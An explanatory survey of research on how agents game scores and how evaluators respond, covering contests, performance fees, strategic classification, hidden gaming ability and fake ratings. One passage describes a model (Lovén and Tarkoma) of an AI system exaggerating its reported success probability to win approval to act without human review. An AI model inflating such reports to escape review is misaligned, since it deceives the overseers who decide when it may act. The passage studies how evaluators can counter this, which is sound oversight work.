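Gambling raises average effort when there are enough contestants. Suppose the prize is worth 1 and the cost of effort is effort squared. With three contestants, gambling lowers average effort from 0.50 to 0.41. With ten, it raises average effort from 0.18 to 0.22 and also leaves the contestants better off. This result depends on the floor that prevents scores from falling below zero. Kim and colleagues contrast it with an earlier model without such a floor, in which contestants take as much risk and make as little effort as possible.

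In research, the evaluator may want scientists to take risks, because she cares about getting the best results and not only about identifying the most able scientists. In *How competition propels scientific risk-taking*, Gross and Bergstrom (2025) model scientists who choose between safe projects and riskier ones that are more valuable if they succeed, with prizes for the most valuable results. In a large community with prizes for a quarter of its members, every scientist picks a project with a 25% chance of success. They suggest that this pressure may offset other incentives that make scientists too cautious.

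When scientists can opt out of competing, a larger prize also attracts more competitors. Suppose an ordinary journal publishes any successful study and an elite journal has room for papers from a quarter of the scientists. If an elite paper is worth twice as much as an ordinary one, half the scientists aim for the elite journal with projects that succeed 50% of the time, and the other half choose safe projects. If an elite paper is worth three times as much, three-quarters of the scientists aim for the elite journal, and their projects succeed only a third of the time.

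### Pay for agents who can gamble

Chosen risk also matters for agents who have no competitors but are paid according to their scores. Suppose a salesperson gets a bonus of 1,000 for selling ten units and nothing for selling fewer. If she sells six units for certain, she gets no bonus. But if she can find a fair gamble with a 60% chance of ten sales and a 40% chance of none, her expected bonus is 600. The bonus therefore works like a commission of 100 per unit up to the target, except that sales become more erratic.

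More generally, an agent who is indifferent to risk and can take any fair gamble will gamble wherever doing so raises her expected pay. Her expected pay then follows the lowest curve that lies on or above the pay schedule and never gets steeper as the score rises. In *Optimal Contracts with a Risk-Taking Agent*, Barron, Georgiadis and Swinkels (2020) find that if the agent is indifferent to risk, the employer can do no better than a linear scheme, in which the weight b is the same at every score. Steeper rewards at high scores would only encourage her to gamble.

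Fund managers often receive a share of their clients' gains without bearing a share of the losses, which gives them a reason to gamble. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows how unskilled managers can exploit such fees by imitating skilled ones. Suppose a skilled manager beats the market by 10% every year, while an unskilled one can only match it. Each year the unskilled manager can place a fair bet that adds 10% to the fund with probability 1/1.1, or about 91%, and otherwise loses everything. Such a bet can look safe, as when a manager sells insurance against a rare disaster and earns a steady income until the disaster happens.

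After ten years, 39% of the unskilled managers who do this will still have a perfect record. If 900 out of 1,000 managers are unskilled, about 350 of them will look exactly like the 100 skilled ones, so only 22% of the managers with perfect records will be skilled. Ten annual returns are less useful for identifying skill here than four rounds were in the contest, because each year exposes only 9% of the remaining imitators, whereas each round of the contest halved the weak agents' chances relative to those of the strong.

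Foster and Young conclude that delaying bonuses or reclaiming them after losses will not solve the problem unless investors can also see what managers are holding. No fee based on returns alone can reward skilled managers while keeping out unskilled ones. Some performance measures are harder to inflate by taking risks, but a measure that uses only past returns cannot reflect a loss that has not yet happened.

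## Manipulation the evaluator can predict and undo

Manipulation can be easier for the evaluator to handle than risk-taking. If extra points are equally hard for every agent to gain, and she knows how hard, she can predict the inflation and remove it, just as the hiring firm could subtract the four points that everybody gained from the book of tricks.

### Signal jamming

Economists use the term signal jamming for cases in which agents use effort or resources to inflate a signal that nobody takes at face value. The idea is central to Bengt Holmström's model of career concerns, in which workers put in extra effort to look more able, and employers expect this and allow for it when they judge ability from output. The effort produces something the employer wants, so it is not gaming. *Efficient Capital Markets, Inefficient Firms* (Stein, 1989) describes a more wasteful version, in which managers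 raise current profits by giving up larger profits later, in the hope of lifting the share price. Investors expect this and discount the profits accordingly, so if one manager stopped, they would think the firm was doing badly.

Suppose a firm pays new employees $100 for every point of estimated quality. Because the scores contain noise, the firm shrinks them with a factor *k* of 0.8, so an extra point of score is worth $80 to an applicant. Coaching that raises a score by *a* points costs $10 × *a*². Its marginal cost is 20*a* dollars per point, which reaches $80 when *a* is 4. Every applicant therefore buys four points, for $160.

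The firm expects this and subtracts four points from every score, so it pays the same salaries as it would without the coaching. But every applicant is $160 worse off. They all still take the coaching, because an applicant who skipped it would save $160 but lose $320 in pay.

A more accurate test increases this waste. If k were only 0.5, an extra point would be worth $50, and applicants would spend $62.50 to gain 2.5 points. When all the error is noise, better measurement doesn't cause this waste.

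### Moving the bar

In an approval decision, the evaluator can make the same correction by changing the approval threshold. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) analyses an agent that reports how likely its proposed action is to succeed and wants permission to go ahead. The paper's main case is an AI system that asks to act without human review. The agent's quality, q, is the true probability of success, which only the agent knows, and its score, s, is the probability it reports.

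A penalty for inaccuracy discourages exaggeration. After the action, the agent loses the squared difference between its report s and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. On average, reporting s instead of its quality q adds (s − q)² to this loss. For example, an agent with a quality of 0.6 loses 0.24 on average if it reports 0.6, and 0.28 if it reports 0.8. The difference is 0.04, which equals (0.8 − 0.6)².

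Suppose the evaluator wants to approve agents with a quality of at least 0.6, and approval is worth 0.04 to each agent in the same units as the penalty. An agent will then exaggerate by up to 0.2 to reach the bar. A bar at 0.6 therefore lets in everyone from 0.4 up, while a bar at 0.8 admits exactly those with a quality of 0.6 or above. With this penalty, the general formula is

bar = target quality + √(value of approval)

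The formula does not use the distribution of quality in the pool. This is a practical advantage over shrinkage, which requires the evaluator to know the average quality and how much it varies.

The evaluator must be able to set the bar above the target by as much as agents will exaggerate. Suppose the target is 0.6 and approval is worth 0.25. Agents will exaggerate by up to 0.5, so the bar would have to be 1.1, but no probability exceeds 1. Even a bar at 1 would let in everyone from 0.5 up. With this target, the method works only if approval is worth no more than 0.4², or 0.16. If it is worth more, the evaluator has to make approval less valuable, for instance by granting it only some of the time.

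The shifted bar gives the right decisions but makes the reports less informative. Agents with a quality between 0.6 and 0.8 all report 0.8, so nobody can tell them apart. Lovén and Tarkoma point out that this does no harm if the report is used only for approval. It matters if someone else relies on the number, as when a doctor reads a triage score or an insurer uses a risk estimate to set a premium. If the chance of approval instead rose linearly with the report, every agent would exaggerate by the same amount, and subtracting a constant would recover each agent's exact quality. But any linear rule would approve some weak agents and reject some strong ones.

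### Strategic classification

Computer scientists call this problem strategic classification. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) models an evaluator who publishes a rule that accepts or rejects people by their recorded features. People can then change those features at a cost that both sides know. For example, a school notices that pupils from homes with many books do well. If it starts to select pupils by the number of books at home, parents can fill the attic with books that nobody reads.

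Suppose the best rule before any gaming would be to admit children from homes with at least 50 books. If a book costs $10 and a place is worth $1,000, a family will buy up to 100 books to get in, so the school should ask for 150. The 150-book rule is exactly as accurate as the 50-book rule was before parents reacted. It still makes some mistakes, because the number of books was never a perfect guide.

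The correction is less complete when the school uses several features. Hardt and colleagues concentrate on costs that they call separable. In the simplest case, every combination of features has a price, and moving to a more expensive combination costs the difference. The best rule is then to accept every applicant whose combination is worth at least a set price. Suppose that a book costs $10 and an extra test mark costs $100 in coaching. The model lets a family exchange 100 books for ten marks without loss, as if it could sell the books at full price and hire a tutor. The school therefore cannot favour marks over books, even if marks are a much better guide to quality. So the school can lose some of the information in the features even when it knows the costs and they are the same for every family. Real families cannot trade books for marks so easily, but Hardt and colleagues prove that,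 for general cost functions, even a close approximation to the best rule can be computationally intractable.

### The cost to qualified agents

Moving the bar also changes who manipulates. In the approval example, only unqualified agents exaggerate when the bar is at 0.6. When the bar is at 0.8, unqualified agents give up, and qualified agents between 0.6 and 0.8 have to exaggerate to be approved. For an agent right at the target of 0.6, exaggerating uses up the whole value of approval.

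*The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (Milli, Miller and colleagues, 2018) defines the social burden of a rule as the average cost qualified people would have to incur to be accepted. It proves that, for a broad class of cost functions, any rule more accurate than the unshifted bar also imposes a higher burden. The table shows this trade-off for the approval example, with quality spread evenly between 0 and 1.

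| Bar | Lowest quality that passes | Unqualified share of those approved | Average cost to a qualified agent, as a share of the value of approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.4 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.7 | 0.5 | 20% | 2% |
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 0% | 17% |

Moving the bar halfway, to 0.7, keeps out half of the unqualified agents who would pass at 0.6, including the least qualified, and imposes about an eighth of the burden of a full shift. Milli and colleagues argue that many evaluators should choose such a compromise. One of their examples is an aid organization after a natural disaster. It needs to avoid wasting supplies on people who game its criteria, but the people who need help most may find it very hard to prove their need.

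The burden can be unequal even if each point is equally hard for everyone to gain. Milli and colleagues examined about 300,000 American credit scores and found that black borrowers who repaid their loans tended to have lower scores than white borrowers who did. If a lender raises its cutoff to allow for gaming, creditworthy black applicants will on average have to raise their scores by more than creditworthy white applicants, and the gap in burden grows with the cutoff. *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden* (2025) notes that accepting equal shares of the qualified people in each group does not guarantee a small gap. Those who miss the cutoff in one group may miss it by more than those in the other.

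Shifting the bar can also waste an opportunity if agents are able to improve. In *On classification of strategic agents who can both game and improve*, Ahmadi, Beyhaghi and colleagues (2022) consider loan applicants who can either rearrange their spending between credit cards, which only makes them look better, or take a course in managing money, which makes them more likely to repay. If the course is the easiest way to reach the bar, the lender should not move it, because everyone who reaches it will deserve the loan. If rearranging the cards is easier, a shifted bar selects exactly those applicants who were creditworthy from the start. But a rule that gave more weight to the course might have made some of the others creditworthy too.

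### Errors about the price

The evaluator has to know how much agents lose by manipulating and how much they gain from approval. Suppose she sets the bar at 0.8 because she believes approval is worth 0.04. If it is really worth 0.09, agents will exaggerate by up to 0.3, and everyone at 0.5 or above will pass. If it is worth only 0.01, qualified agents between 0.6 and 0.7 will not find it worthwhile to reach the bar. If the pool contains both kinds of agent, no single bar is right for all of them. *PAC-Learning for Strategic Classification* (2020) extends the model of Hardt and colleagues to agents who value approval differently, but the evaluator can no longer rely on one simple correction.

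The right bar also depends on the form of the penalty. Under the logarithmic score, another common penalty, an agent loses more and more heavily as the probability it gave to the actual outcome approaches zero. With the same target of 0.6 and the same value of 0.04, Lovén and Tarkoma calculate that the bar should be at 0.73. An evaluator who kept it at 0.8 would turn away qualified agents with a quality of up to about 0.68.

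The evaluator may be able to correct these errors over time. In *Strategic Classification from Revealed Preferences* (2017), the evaluator announces a new rule in each round and improves it by observing how agents respond. Rough estimates may also be good enough. Hardt and colleagues report that on spam reviews from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, their method beat a standard classifier even when their estimate of the spammers' costs was quite inaccurate and there was only a little gaming. But a spam filter only has to beat one that ignores gaming, which is much easier than admitting exactly the right agents.

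Agents also have to know the rule. If the evaluator raises the bar to 0.8 before they find out, qualified agents between 0.6 and 0.8 will fail because they did not realize they had to exaggerate. Milli and colleagues suggest raising the bar gradually, since knowledge of how to game a rule spreads gradually. They mention self-published romance authors who taught one another in private chat groups how to game Amazon's recommendations.

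### Do agents respond exactly?

If agents respond exactly to a bar at 0.8, every agent with a quality between 0.6 and 0.8 reports 0.8, and no reported score falls between 0.6 and 0.8. Jagadeesan, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt (2021) argue in *Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* that real scores rarely look like this.

They point to American credit scores from 2003, when lenders commonly used a cutoff of 620 for their best loans. The scores show no pile at 620 and no gap below it. They also cite Anderson and Magruder's *Learning from the crowd* (2012), which found no significant jump in restaurant ratings at the points where Yelp rounds up to the next half star. Neither case is conclusive. Lenders used different cutoffs and looked at other information, which would blur any pile, and the restaurants may have posted few fake reviews.

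*Manipulation-proof machine learning* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2020) gives more direct evidence from a field experiment in Kenya, which rewarded people if a phone app guessed that they had a high income. Participants who saw the app's formula tended to change their behaviour in the right direction, but by widely varying amounts. Those who did not see it often changed theirs in the wrong direction.

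Exact responses occur where people fully control the score. Scores on New York's high school exit exams used to bunch just above the pass mark because the teachers who graded the exams lifted students over it. The bunching disappeared after the state reformed its grading procedures. The students also wanted to pass, but they could not control their marks so precisely.

Even a few agents who never manipulate can prevent an evaluator from settling on a bar if she keeps adjusting it to her latest data. Suppose again that quality is spread evenly. If all agents respond exactly, any bar from 0.7 to 0.8 is a fixed point, meaning that the scores it produces give her no reason to change it. Now suppose that 1% of agents always report their true quality. With the bar at 0.8, she sees a few honest, qualified agents reporting between 0.6 and 0.8, and lowers the bar to 0.6 to accept them. Unqualified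 agents then raise their scores to exactly 0.6, so she raises the bar slightly, and agents raise their scores to match. This continues until the bar reaches about 0.7, where enough of the agents scoring exactly at the bar are qualified to make the group worth accepting. She then lowers the bar to 0.6 again to accept the honest agents just below it.

Jagadeesan and colleagues prove that such a cycle occurs whenever the share of agents who never manipulate is strictly between zero and one. An evaluator who can commit to a fixed bar can avoid the cycle. She still has to decide where to set the bar, and the answer depends heavily on the details of how agents respond.

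### Agents who misjudge the bar

Jagadeesan and colleagues propose a noisy-response model, in which each agent misperceives the bar for approval but responds optimally to the bar it perceives. The perceived bar is the true bar plus a normally distributed error with mean zero and standard deviation σ. If the true bar is 0.8, an agent that perceives it as 0.75 may raise its score to 0.75 and still fail. Another agent may aim for 0.85 and overshoot, or give up because it thinks the bar is out of reach. No agent spends more on manipulation than approval is worth, which would not be true if the model added noise to the agents' final scores instead.

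The model combines deliberate inflation with random mistakes. The effect of these mistakes on scores depends on where the bar is and how much passing is worth, so they are not noise in the strict sense. They still smooth out the pile at the bar and the gap below it. As σ approaches zero, the distribution of scores approaches the one that exact responses would produce. When σ is very large, few agents perceive a bar that is just within reach, so few of them manipulate successfully.

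Small mistakes can greatly change the best bar. Suppose σ is 0.1 in the approval example and the evaluator's gain from approving an agent is its quality minus 0.6. The table gives her total gain as a share of what it would be if she observed quality directly.

| Bar | Gain if agents respond exactly | Gain if agents misjudge the bar |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 75% | 94% |
| 0.66 | 88% | 97% |
| 0.80 | 100% | 85% |

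With noisy responses, the best bar is about 0.66, and the fully shifted bar is worse than no shift. At least half of the agents below any bar now fail to reach it, because they aim too low or give up. This keeps out many unqualified agents when the bar is at 0.6, but excludes mainly qualified ones when it is at 0.8. The burden on qualified agents is also less than 1% of the value of approval at 0.66, instead of 17%.

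Jagadeesan and colleagues prove a more general result. They consider all models in which agents never spend more than acceptance is worth and a lower bar never hurts an agent's chances. Under mild further conditions, assuming exact responses leads to the highest bar of any of these models, and so the greatest social burden. An evaluator who is unsure how people respond should therefore not treat exact responses as a neutral default.

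Agents in the noisy-response model act as if their perception of the bar were correct, but people who know they may be wrong often leave a safety margin. A student who thinks the pass mark is about 60 may aim for 70. If most agents do this, more of them will clear the bar than in the model, and the best bar will be higher.

The evaluator can estimate σ before she introduces a rule, for example by asking a sample of agents where they think the bar is. Jagadeesan and colleagues show that a small error in this estimate does only limited damage. But their model assumes that good and bad agents misjudge the bar to the same extent. If some agents can pay for better information about the rule, they differ in gaming ability, and a single value of σ will not describe them all.

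## Manipulation that differs between agents

When agents differ in gaming ability and the evaluator cannot observe that ability, she can no longer remove the inflation from each score. Suppose an extra point on the hiring test is still worth $80 to every applicant. For half of them, coaching that adds *a* points costs $5 × *a*², so they buy eight points, where the marginal cost of $10 × *a* reaches $80. The others pay $20 × *a*², perhaps because no good coach lives nearby, and buy only two. The firm can subtract the average gain of five points from everyone, which leaves half the scores three points too high and the other half three points too low.

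An applicant with a raw score of 78 may therefore have a quality of 70 or 76. If gaming ability is unrelated to quality, the error left after the correction averages zero at every level of quality, as luck does. Unlike luck, its size depends on what the firm pays. If a point were worth only $40, the two groups would gain four points and one, and the remaining error would shrink from three points to one and a half.

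### From favouritism to gaming ability

An early version of this idea concerned bosses. Prendergast and Topel (1996), in *Favoritism in Organizations*, study a firm that has to rely on a supervisor's opinion of a worker. The supervisor likes some workers and dislikes others, and the firm does not know which. He gains when a worker he likes earns more, but he pays a penalty that rises with the square of the gap between his report and the firm's own information. The bias that suits him best is

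bias = liking for the worker × weight of the report in the worker's pay / price of bias

where the price measures how severe the penalty is. Suppose he values an extra dollar for a favourite as much as ten cents for himself, each point of his report adds $80 to the worker's pay, and the price is 4. He will then report two points too many (0.1 × 80 / 4 = 2). A worker he dislikes equally strongly will get two points too few.

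Prendergast and Topel stress that favouritism is "not formally the same as noisy monitoring", because the pay contract makes the reports less accurate. The firm should therefore give the supervisor's opinion less weight than its accuracy would justify, and rely more on things he cannot distort, such as seniority. Supervisors enjoy power over their subordinates, however, and may accept lower wages in return for it. If the firm can reduce their wages by the right amount, and favouritism does no harm except to make workers' pay riskier, the firm should set the worker's incentives as if favouritism did not exist. Few lenders or examiners could recover the benefits of gaming in this way.

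Fischer and Verrecchia (2000), in *Reporting Bias*, apply similar reasoning to company accounts. In their model, investors are unsure what the manager wants. He might be about to sell shares and want a high price, or about to buy some and want a low one. Bertomeu, Cheynel and colleagues explain that investors who do not know a manager's incentives cannot work out the bias, so it adds noise to the report. In Stein's model, investors knew why managers inflated profits and could allow for it.

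The share price therefore responds less to reported earnings when managers can bias their reports more easily or when investors are less certain of managers' aims. Greater uncertainty also reduces the average correction investors make, since managers have less reason to inflate a report that moves the price less. If the uncertainty is large enough, managers benefit on average from being able to bias their reports, which gives them a motive to lobby for flexible accounting rules.

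In *Muddled Information*, Frankel and Kartik (2019) describe the general problem that, as the stakes rise, agents' actions reveal more about their ability to game the measure and less about what they would have done if nobody were judging them.

### A model of hidden gaming ability

In *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, Frankel and Kartik ask how much an evaluator should rely on such scores. She sets an outcome equal to b × s plus a constant, and wants it to be as close as possible to each agent's quality. An agent's gaming ability is g, and m measures how easy the score is for everyone to manipulate. Raising the score by *a* points costs the agent *a*²/(2mg), so the marginal cost is *a*/(mg). Each point is worth b to the agent, which therefore stops at *a* = mbg. The score is then

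s = q + m × b × g

and the error has a variance of m²b²var(g). Doubling the weight quadruples this variance. With a weight of zero, the score equals quality, because the model leaves out ordinary luck.

The evaluator can choose the constant so that the outcome is right on average. If quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, both have a variance of one, and m is 1, her average squared error is

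loss = (1 − b)² + b⁴

The first term arises because a weight below one makes the outcome respond too little to real differences in quality. The second comes from gaming. Agents inflate their scores in proportion to b, and the evaluator multiplies the inflated score by b, so the resulting error in the outcome is proportional to b² and the squared error to b⁴.

An evaluator who calibrates the score while nothing depends on it will find that it matches quality perfectly, and may decide to take it at face value. Her loss will then be 1, the same as if she ignored the scores and gave everyone the average outcome.

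### Refitting the rule

Suppose she measures the true quality of a sample of agents and regresses quality on score. The best coefficient is the ordinary shrinkage factor, which here equals 1/(1 + b²). When the current weight is 1, the regression gives 0.5, which she adopts as the new weight. Agents then game half as much, so the error variance falls to a quarter of its previous value and the next regression gives 0.8. If she keeps refitting, the weight moves to 0.61, then 0.73, and settles at a fixed point of 0.682, where her loss is 0.318.

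If the error had been noise with a variance of one, the first regression and every later one would have given 0.5, and no other weight would have done better. The first set of scores could look identical in the two cases, and only the response to the new weight would differ.

Refitting may never converge. If quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated and m equals 1, this happens when the standard deviation of gaming ability is more than twice that of quality. When it is three times as large, the weight ends up alternating between about 0.87 and 0.13. The high weight leads to so much gaming that the evaluator almost ignores the score in the next round. Agents then game much less, so she raises the weight again. Her loss is above 5 in the rounds with the high weight, much more than if she ignored the scores.

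### Why a lower weight does better

Frankel and Kartik prove that an evaluator who can commit to a rule should choose a weight below the fixed point, even when refitting converges to it. In the example, the best weight is 0.590, which reduces her loss to 0.289.

They divide the loss into two parts. Information loss is the error that would remain if she made the best linear use of the scores. Misallocation loss is the extra error from using a different weight.

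| Weight | Information loss | Misallocation loss | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 1.000 |
| 0.682 (fixed point) | 0.318 | 0 | 0.318 |
| 0.65 | 0.297 | 0.004 | 0.301 |
| 0.590 (best) | 0.258 | 0.031 | 0.289 |
| 0.5 | 0.200 | 0.113 | 0.313 |
| 0 | 0 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

At the fixed point, misallocation loss is at its minimum of zero, so a small change in the weight hardly affects it. Information loss falls steadily as the weight falls, because agents game less. Lowering the weight from 0.682 to 0.65 raises misallocation loss by 0.004 and reduces information loss by 0.021. Below 0.590, lowering the weight further raises misallocation loss by more than it reduces information loss.

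The evaluator must commit to the best weight, 0.590, because it looks too low once the scores are in. With that weight in place, a regression gives 0.74, so she could improve this round's decisions by relying on the scores more. If agents expect her to do so, they will game more, and she will end up back at the fixed point.

In this example, the best weight gives a loss only about 9% lower than the fixed point does, though agents also spend about a quarter less on gaming. If quality and gaming ability are uncorrelated, the best weight is at least 79% of the fixed point, however much gaming ability varies. The weight need not be exact, since any value between about 0.49 and 0.68 gives a lower loss than the fixed point here.

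A more serious risk is that the error is ordinary noise rather than gaming. The scores at the fixed point would look the same with noise of variance 0.466. In that case the best weight would be 0.682, and cutting it to 0.590 would raise the loss by 0.013. If the error is gaming, the same cut lowers the loss by 0.028. An evaluator who cares only about accuracy should therefore make the cut if she thinks the chance of gaming is at least one in three.

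### Why retesting does not help

Suppose the hiring firm's employees take a new test every year, each with the same effect on pay, and coaching continues to raise the scores of one half by eight points and those of the other half by two. Averaging nine tests still cuts the standard deviation of luck from six points to two, but relative to the average lift of five points, one half's scores remain three points too high and the other half's three points too low. The total error has a standard deviation of about 3.6 points, and further tests cannot bring it below three.

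Retesting can mislead an evaluator, because the correlation between two tests shows how much to shrink the scores only when the error is noise. In Frankel and Kartik's model, two tests with the same weight agree perfectly, because both scores reflect the same quality and the same gaming. An evaluator who relied on this agreement would conclude that the scores needed no shrinkage, although with a weight of 1 only half of their variance comes from quality.

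More tests do help if they share a single reward and agents have to game each one separately. If nine tests split the reward that one test would carry, each is worth a ninth as much, so agents inflate each score by a ninth as much. The improvement comes from the lower stakes on each test, and it disappears if the same coaching raises all nine scores at once.

### When quality and gaming ability are related

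The calculations so far assume that gaming ability is unrelated to quality. Frankel and Kartik expect a positive correlation in school testing, because well-off families can pay for both a better education and more test preparation. A positive correlation makes the evaluator's task easier, since the pupils who gain most from coaching tend to be the ones she wants to favour. If the correlation is 0.5 and the other numbers stay the same, the lowest possible loss falls from 0.289 to 0.145. The best weight rises only slightly, to 0.61.

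A negative correlation is plausible on a shopping site, where the sellers most willing to buy fake reviews may also sell worse products. Suppose a seller with a quality of 80 adds two points to its rating, while one with a quality of 60 adds ten. Their ratings are 82 and 70, so a difference of 20 in quality becomes a difference of 12 in ratings. To undo this compression, the site might have to give each rating point a weight greater than one. With a correlation of −0.9 and m equal to 1, a weight greater than one is the best policy whenever gaming ability varies less than 45% as much as quality.

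Refitting is particularly dangerous in such cases. Each time the evaluator raises the weight to spread the ratings out, poor sellers buy more reviews and compress them again. Suppose the correlation is −0.99 and gaming ability varies 27% as much as quality. The only fixed point is then a weight of 3.4, with a loss of 0.72, whereas committing to a weight of 1.6 gives a loss of 0.02. Correlations this strong must be rare, but the example shows that the value of commitment can far exceed 9%. In every case, the best weight is below any positive fixed point.

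### Evaluators who value gaming ability

The advice can reverse if the evaluator wants to measure gaming ability itself. A college may think that a student who is good at preparing for tests will also do well in later courses. Raising the stakes makes gaming ability account for more of the variation in scores, so a college that cared only about this skill would want high stakes.

Frankel and Kartik work out where the advice changes for an evaluator who wants the outcome to match a weighted average of quality and gaming ability, when the two are uncorrelated. If m is 1, she should go below the fixed point if gaming ability makes up less than 38% of this average, and above it otherwise. If m is 2, the threshold is 50%. The threshold does not depend on how much quality or gaming ability varies.

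The best weight also depends on the evaluator's other aims. An employer who profits from the extra output that workers produce to impress him may want a higher weight, while a government that cares about the time citizens waste on qualifying for a benefit should choose an even lower one. Neither aim affects the fixed point, because once agents have acted, the evaluator only wants to match each agent's outcome to their type.

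### Rules that are not linear

Frankel and Kartik consider only linear rules, partly because these rules are simple and widely used. If quality and gaming ability are jointly normal, a linear fixed point remains a fixed point even when the evaluator can use any rule. But the best rule she could commit to might not be linear.

Qian and Yu (2026), in *Screening AI-equipped applicants*, let an employer use any hiring rule, including ones that give applicants a chance of a job instead of a definite answer. The employer can see an applicant's credentials and work history, but must infer other qualities from materials such as cover letters, which generative AI can improve without making the applicant better at the job. Applicants differ in how much they must spend to polish these materials. Qian and Yu judge each rule by the value of the people hired, minus what applicants spend on manipulation.

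They prove that as this hidden ability becomes more widely dispersed, the benefit of using the materials shrinks to zero under every possible rule, and the best policy approaches hiring on credentials and work history alone. This supports Frankel and Kartik's finding that the best linear weight falls to zero as gaming ability varies more.

A nonlinear rule can still reveal some information if gaming ability has an upper limit. Suppose that, among applicants with the same credentials, hidden quality is spread evenly from 0 to 10, and the most that each would inflate a report is spread evenly from 0 to 20 points. If the employer demands a report of 25, applicants can succeed only if their quality is at least 5 and they are also very good at gaming. About 6% succeed, and their average quality is 8.3, compared with 5 for the whole group. If the limit on inflation were 40 points and the employer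 demanded 45, the successful applicants would have the same average quality, but only about 3% would succeed.

Qian and Yu use this idea in what they call a dual-track mechanism. The employer hires the applicants with the best credentials without asking them for a report. Some of those who would otherwise be rejected may then try to qualify through a demanding report. When gaming ability varies widely among applicants, this simple scheme captures almost all of the small benefit that any rule could obtain.

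An employer who ignores applicants' costs would hire nearly the same people, but might make them spend almost the full value of the job on their reports. These results assume that, among applicants with the same credentials, gaming ability is unrelated to hidden quality. Qian and Yu acknowledge evidence that AI assistance helps weaker writers and applicants most, which suggests the assumption may fail.

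### A limit on scores

An evaluator may need to underuse scores even when every agent has the same gaming ability. In an example from Frankel and Kartik, every student can get the highest score. Suppose half the students are good, with quality 1, and half are poor, with quality 0. Good students always pass a test, while poor ones can pass only by gaming it, which lowers their payoff by 0.4.

If the evaluator makes the best use of the results, everybody passes and gets an outcome of 0.5, for a loss of 0.25. If she instead commits to giving 0.7 to those who pass and 0.3 to those who fail, poor students gain nothing by gaming the test. Her loss falls to 0.09, since each outcome is wrong by 0.3. She can now tell from the results exactly who is good, but she must still give good students less than they deserve and poor students more, because the poor students would game the test again if they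 expected her to correct this.

### Competition between evaluators

A large search engine or shopping site may be able to resist this temptation, because its own rule largely determines how much gaming takes place. A small lender cannot, because its rule has almost no effect on gaming. If it gives credit scores less weight than would be best given how borrowers already behave, it makes worse loans than its rivals.

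Suppose many small lenders use the same score, and borrowers respond to the average weight. If all the lenders used a weight of 0.590, any one of them could reduce its loss from 0.289 to 0.258 by switching to 0.74. But if they all try to gain this way, they end up at the fixed point, where each has a loss of 0.318. Frankel and Kartik therefore interpret the fixed point as a prediction for competitive markets. They suggest that college admissions may become less accurate as colleges compete more.

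*Muddled Information* shows that existing observers can also become worse informed when more observers see agents' actions. Suppose a lender uses a credit score with a weight of 0.590, and an insurer whose decisions matter as much to borrowers as the lender's starts to use it with the same weight. Borrowers then face twice the weight, so the variance due to gaming quadruples. The share of the variation in quality that the score cannot explain rises from 26% to 58%, even though the lender has not changed its rule.

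Frankel and Kartik suggest that government intervention could improve on the competitive outcome. A regulator might, for example, cap the weight that lenders put on the score. A cap of 0.590 would be right if the standard deviation of gaming ability were 1, as in the main example. If the standard deviation were 1.5, the cap would have no effect, because competing lenders would settle on a weight of 0.574 anyway. But if it were 0.5, they would have settled on 0.85, and the cap would raise their loss from 0.15 to 0.20.

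## Manipulation assumed to be the worst possible

An evaluator who does not know how widely gaming ability varies can still assume a limit on what manipulators are able to do. She then looks for the rule that does best if they do as much damage as the limit permits:

best rule = the rule with the highest value of (its worst result under any permitted manipulation)

The limit on manipulation may be a distance, a share of the data or a set of actions. As an example of a distance, suppose the hiring firm knows only that coaching adds between zero and ten points to a score. An applicant who scores 78 then has a quality between 68 and 78. An estimate of 73 is off by at most five points, and any other estimate could be off by more. The firm can make this estimate without assuming anything about how many applicants pay for coaching.

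The guarantee has a greater downside when the firm has to accept or reject people. To be sure of hiring nobody whose quality is below 70, it must require a score of 80. That bar excluded the same people when all agents exaggerated as much as they needed to, but here it also turns away uncoached applicants whose quality is between 70 and 80.

### Fake ratings

Statisticians call data contaminated when an adversary may set a share of it to any values. Suppose a restaurant's genuine ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, average 6, and 5% of all its ratings are fakes at 10. The fakes raise the mean from 6 to 0.95 × 6 + 0.05 × 10 = 6.2.

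With 100 ratings, the standard error (the typical error due to chance) is about 0.2, the same as the bias. With 10,000 ratings, the standard error falls to about 0.02 but the bias stays at 0.2. The usual 95% confidence interval would then run from about 6.16 to 6.24, which looks precise but excludes the true average. A rival who posted fake ratings of 1 could do slightly more damage, lowering the mean to 5.75.

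The median, the middle rating when all are put in order, moves less. With 5% fakes at the top, it exceeds 0.5/0.95, or 52.6%, of the genuine ratings. If the genuine ratings roughly follow a bell curve, the median is then 6.13. The table gives the typical error (the root mean square, which combines bias and chance) for both summaries.

| Summary | 100 ratings | 10,000 ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Mean, no fakes | 0.20 | 0.02 |
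| Median, no fakes | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Mean, 5% fakes at 10 | 0.28 | 0.20 |
| Median, 5% fakes at 10 | 0.29 | 0.13 |

With 100 ratings, the median is no better than the mean even with fake ratings included, because it uses the genuine ratings less efficiently. It does better only when there are enough ratings for chance to have little effect.

The difference is much larger if the scale has no upper limit, as with the number of times people have played a song. If the 5% of fakes had a value of 1,000 instead of 10, the mean would be 55.7 and the median would still be 6.13. An adversary can move the mean as far as he likes with a single fake, but he needs to control half of the data to do the same to the median. On the ten-point scale, the cap already limits how far fakes can move the mean, and once a third of the ratings are fakes, the median is off by about as much as the mean.

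The median can also mislead without any fakes. If 80% of customers give a restaurant 7 and 20% give it 2, the mean is 6 and the standard deviation is 2, as before, but the median is 7. An evaluator who used the median to estimate the mean would be off by 1, five times the error the fakes caused.

### The error floor

No other summary has a better guarantee than the median here, if the genuine ratings follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. Suppose two restaurants have true averages of 5.87 and 6.13, so their bell curves overlap almost completely. An adversary can add fakes to each restaurant's page at the values where the other restaurant has more genuine ratings. If he controls 5% of the ratings on each page, he can just make the two pages look identical.

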